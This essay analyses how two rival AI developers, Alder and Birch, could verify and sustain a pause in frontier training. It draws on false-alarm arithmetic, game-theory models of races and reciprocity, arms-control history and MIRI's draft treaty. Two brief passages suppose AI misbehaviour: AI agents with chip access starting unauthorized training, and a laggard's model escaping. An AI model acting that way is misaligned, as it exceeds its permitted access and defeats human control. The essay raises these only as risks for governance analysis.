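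The remaining lead is the original lead minus Birch's speed multiplied by the delay. If AI-assisted research doubled Birch's speed, it would make ten months of progress in five, and Alder would end up two months behind even if its estimate of an eight-month lead was right. The delay also includes the time Alder needs to restart. If preparing a new training run took two months, the five-month delay would become seven, and an eight-month lead would shrink to one month at Birch's usual speed.

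Birch has no lead to serve as a buffer against cheating. It is eight months behind Alder, and would be 13 months behind if Alder cheated for five months before Birch noticed. Birch may therefore want faster detection than Alder does, even though its models are weaker and its intelligence service may be too.

### False alarms over two years

A long pause gives analysts many chances to make a mistake. Suppose Alder reviews the evidence every month, and each review has a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that Birch is cheating. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38 percent. If every alarm ended the pause, two compliant rivals would have only about a 62 percent chance of keeping it for two years.

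Alder could require two independent confirmations before it acts, perhaps one from satellite images and one from human sources. If each has a 2 percent false-alarm rate, both will raise a false alarm in the same review only 0.04 percent of the time, and the chance of a false alarm in two years falls to about 1 percent. Requiring both also makes Alder more likely to miss real cheating. If each method detects it in 60 percent of reviews, both will detect it in only 36 percent.

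That drawback is smaller than it looks if Alder keeps reviewing the evidence. The average time to detection rises from 1.7 months to 2.8, so the stricter rule shortens the lead by about one month. But a long delay also becomes more likely, because the chance that Alder still hasn't detected the cheating after five reviews rises from 1 percent to 11 percent. A leader with eight months to spare should probably accept this, while one with only two months might not.

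One alarm can justify different actions, depending on how probable cheating must be before Alder resumes. At these rates, an alarm is 30 times as probable if Birch is cheating as if it isn't. If Alder initially put the probability of cheating at 5 percent, Bayes' rule raises it to 61 percent after one alarm and 98 percent after two. The first adviser would resume after one alarm, and the second would wait for another.

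All of this assumes that the errors are independent, and they often aren't. If Alder never searches a region, its twenty-fourth review will miss a hidden site there just as its first did. A shared error like the one in the dispute over Soviet test yields could set off an alarm every month.

### Reciprocity when players make mistakes

Game theorists often study cooperation with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. In a well-known strategy called tit-for-tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A reciprocal pause is a lot like tit-for-tat, and a single error can undo it. If Alder resumes training for a month by mistake, Birch resumes the next month in reply, while Alder pauses again. Alder then trains the following month in reply to Birch, and they keep alternating.

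In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Wu and Axelrod looked for strategies that recover from random errors in carrying out a choice, using computer tournaments, theoretical analysis, and simulations in which successful strategies spread. A generous version of tit-for-tat, which lets some defections go unanswered, did very well against players that hadn't adapted to errors. For example, if Alder and Birch each ignored a third of the other's defections at random, an accidental defection would set off two retaliations on average. Against players that had adapted, a contrite version, which accepts retaliation for its own mistaken defections without answering it, restored cooperation even faster.

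Contrition requires a player to know that it made the mistake. Alder could realistically know this if one of its own teams kept training after an order to stop. But in a false alarm, Alder has misjudged what Birch did, so it thinks its own resumption was justified and sees Birch's reply as more cheating. It can't be contrite until it discovers the error, which has sometimes taken governments years. Generosity works without that discovery, but it puts Alder at a large disadvantage when each unanswered violation might last five months.

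George Downs and David Rocke simulated a harder problem in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. In tacit bargaining, a state tries to influence a rival through actions instead of words. Their simulation starts with two states already in an arms race, each building at the rate it prefers. One slows down and watches. The rival might match the cut, make a smaller one, or keep building, and the first state can only guess how probable each response is. Downs and Rocke compared seven strategies, and the best one depended on those guesses. They also assumed that the states' perceptions were biased. They thought it would be historically naive to assume less bias, but found that more bias made tacit bargaining almost impossible.

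In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily halve its nuclear forces by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 meters of earth over half its Minuteman silos. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and make the arrangement permanent if it did. Soviet satellites could have seen the earth piled over the silos. A rival that needed five months to confirm a halt in AI training would miss a six-week deadline.

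Gestures of this kind have sometimes worked. In September and October 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced major withdrawals of shorter-range nuclear weapons without first negotiating a treaty. But relations were unusually good by then, and both presidents explained publicly what they were doing.

A rival can also break a pause without its leaders deciding to cheat. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list problems of control among the obstacles to ending an arms race, alongside deliberate deception, poor intelligence and misinterpretation. In an AI pause, a research team might ignore the order to stop, or AI agents with access to the chips might start unauthorized work. Alder would see real training at Birch and could easily mistake it for Birch's policy.

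### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better information can make a race more dangerous, although the models of reciprocity suggest it should help. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. Precautions therefore make disaster less likely but slow a team down.

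The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the risk for two teams with capabilities that range from 0 to 2, so hostile that each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. It is 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

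When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. At maximum hostility, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a limit of 1. A team that knows it is ahead by only 0.1 therefore runs a 90 percent risk of disaster, while one that is ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but they win only against other weak teams. With less hostility, public information can be safer than private information. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

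Their model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They consider two states and give each a probability of winning:

probability that state 1 wins = eᵐᵏ¹ ÷ (eᵐᵏ¹ + eᵐᵏ²)

Here k1 and k2 are the states' performance, again capability minus safety, and m measures how decisive a lead is. If state 1 leads by 0.5, it wins 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when m is 10.

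The conclusion about information changes when luck helps decide who wins. Public knowledge of capabilities still makes a close race more dangerous, but some states also learn from it that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger unless leads are very decisive. In one example they chart, public information is the more dangerous condition only when m exceeds 6, the point at which a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time. They also find that states take more risks when the loser's experiments, as well as the winner's, could cause the disaster. This assumption seems realistic for AI, since a laggard's model could also escape.

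Their historical examples are mixed evidence. They argue that Sputnik started a race by showing that the Soviets were close, and that South Africa avoided one by hiding its nuclear program. They use the missile gap to show the danger of private information, but the American buildup continued after officials learned that the Soviets were not ahead.

Hostility may also change how a laggard reacts to learning that it is far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, compares races with different gaps between competitors and different degrees of hostility. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap makes a race safer between mild competitors but riskier between bitter ones. If Washington and Beijing are bitter competitors, telling the laggard how far behind it is might not make it more cautious.

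### Inspections that reassure one side and expose the other

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) study whether rivals can keep an agreement at all. They model one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. The first state can stay closed, leaving the second to rely on its own intelligence, or it can allow inspections. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they may also reveal information that would help the watching state in a war or an arms race.

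For an agreement to hold, cheating has to be a bad bet. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, Coe and Vaynman's condition is roughly

(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × B − c

Here s is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects it first. R is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying, B is the benefit of succeeding instead of being punished, and c is the program's cost. The cheater loses the reward if its rival detects the program or if the program succeeds and becomes known. With s at 10 percent, R at 5, B at 20 and c at 0.2, the agreement holds if d is at least 29 percent. If B were 40, d would have to be at least 73 percent, so an agreement needs more inspection when a lead in AI appears more valuable.

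No agreement is possible if the inspection needed to verify it would leave the inspected state too vulnerable. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

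Britain faced a milder version of the same problem between the world wars. It accepted limits on battleships, which spies could easily count, but resisted inspections of its army because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen. Birch might likewise refuse to open a data center because inspectors would learn how few good chips it had.

Clever inspection procedures can ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed for data centers have a similar purpose.

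In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watching state can miss cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. The model therefore leaves out an important risk for a long pause, which is that a false-alarm rate of 2 percent a month could make it collapse even if both states were complying.

### Where the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues warn against knowing too much about a rival, while Coe and Vaynman treat knowing too little as a reason agreements fail. They differ partly because they describe different situations. Armstrong and colleagues describe a race with no agreement, where news that a rival is close makes everyone hurry. Coe and Vaynman describe rivals who would both prefer to stop if they could trust each other. The effect also depends on the kind of information. Knowing whether Birch is training helps a pause, but knowing exactly how close Birch has come makes a race more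 dangerous.

This is an argument for a pause that starts at once instead of waiting for a trigger. A capability trigger requires Alder and Birch to keep measuring the gap between them while both are still racing, and the readings will become most alarming just before they are due to stop. An immediate pause mostly requires evidence about activity.

The models also differ on punishment. Wu and Axelrod's results favor some forgiveness, while Coe and Vaynman's agreements depend on detected cheating always drawing a response. Both can be right if Alder forgives when the evidence is weak but responds firmly when it is strong, for example by requiring two confirmations before resuming. Downs and Rocke's result is the most worrying, because none of these strategies helps much if Alder's analysts interpret nearly everything Birch does as hostile.

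### From suspicion to action

The obvious first step is to ask the rival for an explanation. A rival with an innocent one can often support it with something checkable, such as maintenance records or a visit. MIRI's draft agreement would require the accused party to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Asking therefore uses up very little of an eight-month lead, though it also gives a cheater a chance to hide the evidence.

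Baker and colleagues note that if the rival refuses to answer, inspectors could presume a violation, as they can in nuclear nonproliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. The second option is better because obstruction can breach a state's obligations and still be poor evidence of hidden weapons, as Iraq's was.

Asking a precise question can expose a source. If only six people at Birch know about a training run, a question that mentions its start date may lead investigators to the one who talked. Coe and Vaynman mention a related dilemma, in which disclosing evidence of cheating makes future cheating harder to detect or weakens other states' reasons to comply. Alder could look for a satellite image that supports the same point and show that instead. It could also ask about the suspicious building along with several others, so that Birch can't tell which one prompted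 the question.

A trusted third party can also help. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used satellite images and documents from member states, including in its work on Iran's undeclared enrichment. MIRI's draft includes a technical body to receive intelligence and protect whistleblowers' identities. But it also requires that body to give Washington and Beijing everything it receives, unfiltered. If this requirement is read literally, the body would have to give Beijing an American report about a hidden Chinese data center.

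In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials met regularly in private to discuss compliance with their first missile agreements. Soon afterwards American satellites found new Soviet silos that could have been illegal missile launchers. The Soviets told the commission that the silos were for launch control, and further intelligence persuaded the United States that this was true. The commission couldn't settle a later dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States discovered in 1983 and said broke the treaty on missile defenses. The Soviets insisted for years that the radar tracked objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

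Such a commission gives both sides time to look for more evidence before anyone makes a public accusation, and officials who meet regularly can clear up small misunderstandings with little effort. For an AI pause, it would work best if technical staff attended and could call a meeting within days. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in 2026 might develop into such a commission.

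Alder can also respond in steps, because the threshold formula gives a different threshold for each response. Preparing to resume, without actually training, might leave Alder 0.1 worse off if Birch is honest and 1 better off if Birch is cheating. Preparing is then worthwhile once the chance of cheating passes 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 percent. Resuming fully does more harm if Birch is honest, so it needs stronger evidence. Between the two, Alder could review the evidence weekly, ask for an inspection, or resume for a fixed period and announce what would make it stop again. It should explain its preparations to Birch, whose analysts could otherwise mistake them for a decision to resume.

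### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is a full treaty text, with commentary, for an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

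The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose gives national intelligence an official role. Each country would use its own technical means to check compliance, consistent with international law, and would promise not to interfere with the others' means or defeat them through deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues borrowed this language from the 1972 treaty on missile defenses and cite similar clauses in SALT I, the 1987 missile treaty and START I. The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort, because Scher and colleagues expect neither to accept a conclusion that its own analysts hadn't reached.

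The old clauses against interference protected satellites, but MIRI's definition of technical means also includes cyber operations, which could let a spy copy a model. If China then fixed the security hole that an American spy had used, the United States could call the fix interference. Negotiators would probably have to list which kinds of observation the clause protects and leave developers free to defend their model weights.

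The draft also allows inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The other would at least see the refusal, and could then rely on its own intelligence.

A party that suspects cheating has few lawful ways to resume its own training. Withdrawal requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of chips. Instead, the draft would have the other parties stop the cheater. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, after which they would have to state publicly what would make them stop.

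That makes a false alarm far more harmful than it would be in an ordinary reciprocal pause. If bombing an innocent rival did 20 units of harm and stopping a real cheater prevented 3, Alder would need to be at least 87 percent sure that its rival was cheating before it attacked. The standard in the draft is "credible evidence", with no probability given. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

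### When a company has to decide

The same formula applies to a company, but with different numbers. Its loss from pausing includes customers, investors and staff who may not come back, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people, so it will tend to demand more certainty than the public would want. A government could lower the company's threshold by sharing the loss. If subsidies or guaranteed contracts cut L from 3 to 1.5 while G stayed at 1, the threshold would fall from 75 to 60 percent.

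Leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so they need to detect cheating quickly. A company with a three-month lead that took five months to notice it would finish two months behind. But a company can probably restart faster than a government could negotiate a response. It can't launch satellites or impose sanctions, and an independent auditor would have to do much of the work of a consultation body because of competition law.

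Companies also have more rivals to watch. If a company has five competitors and thinks each has a 90 percent chance of having paused, the chance that all five have paused is only 59 percent, assuming they decide independently. To reach 75 percent, it would need to be about 94 percent sure of each. Having more competitors also makes false alarms more likely. If the monthly false-alarm rate is 2 percent for each of the five, a company that resumed whenever it suspected any of them would have a 91 percent chance of ending the pause by mistake within two years. It would do better to resume only if a competitor close enough to overtake it appeared to be cheating, and to report suspicions about the others to the auditor.
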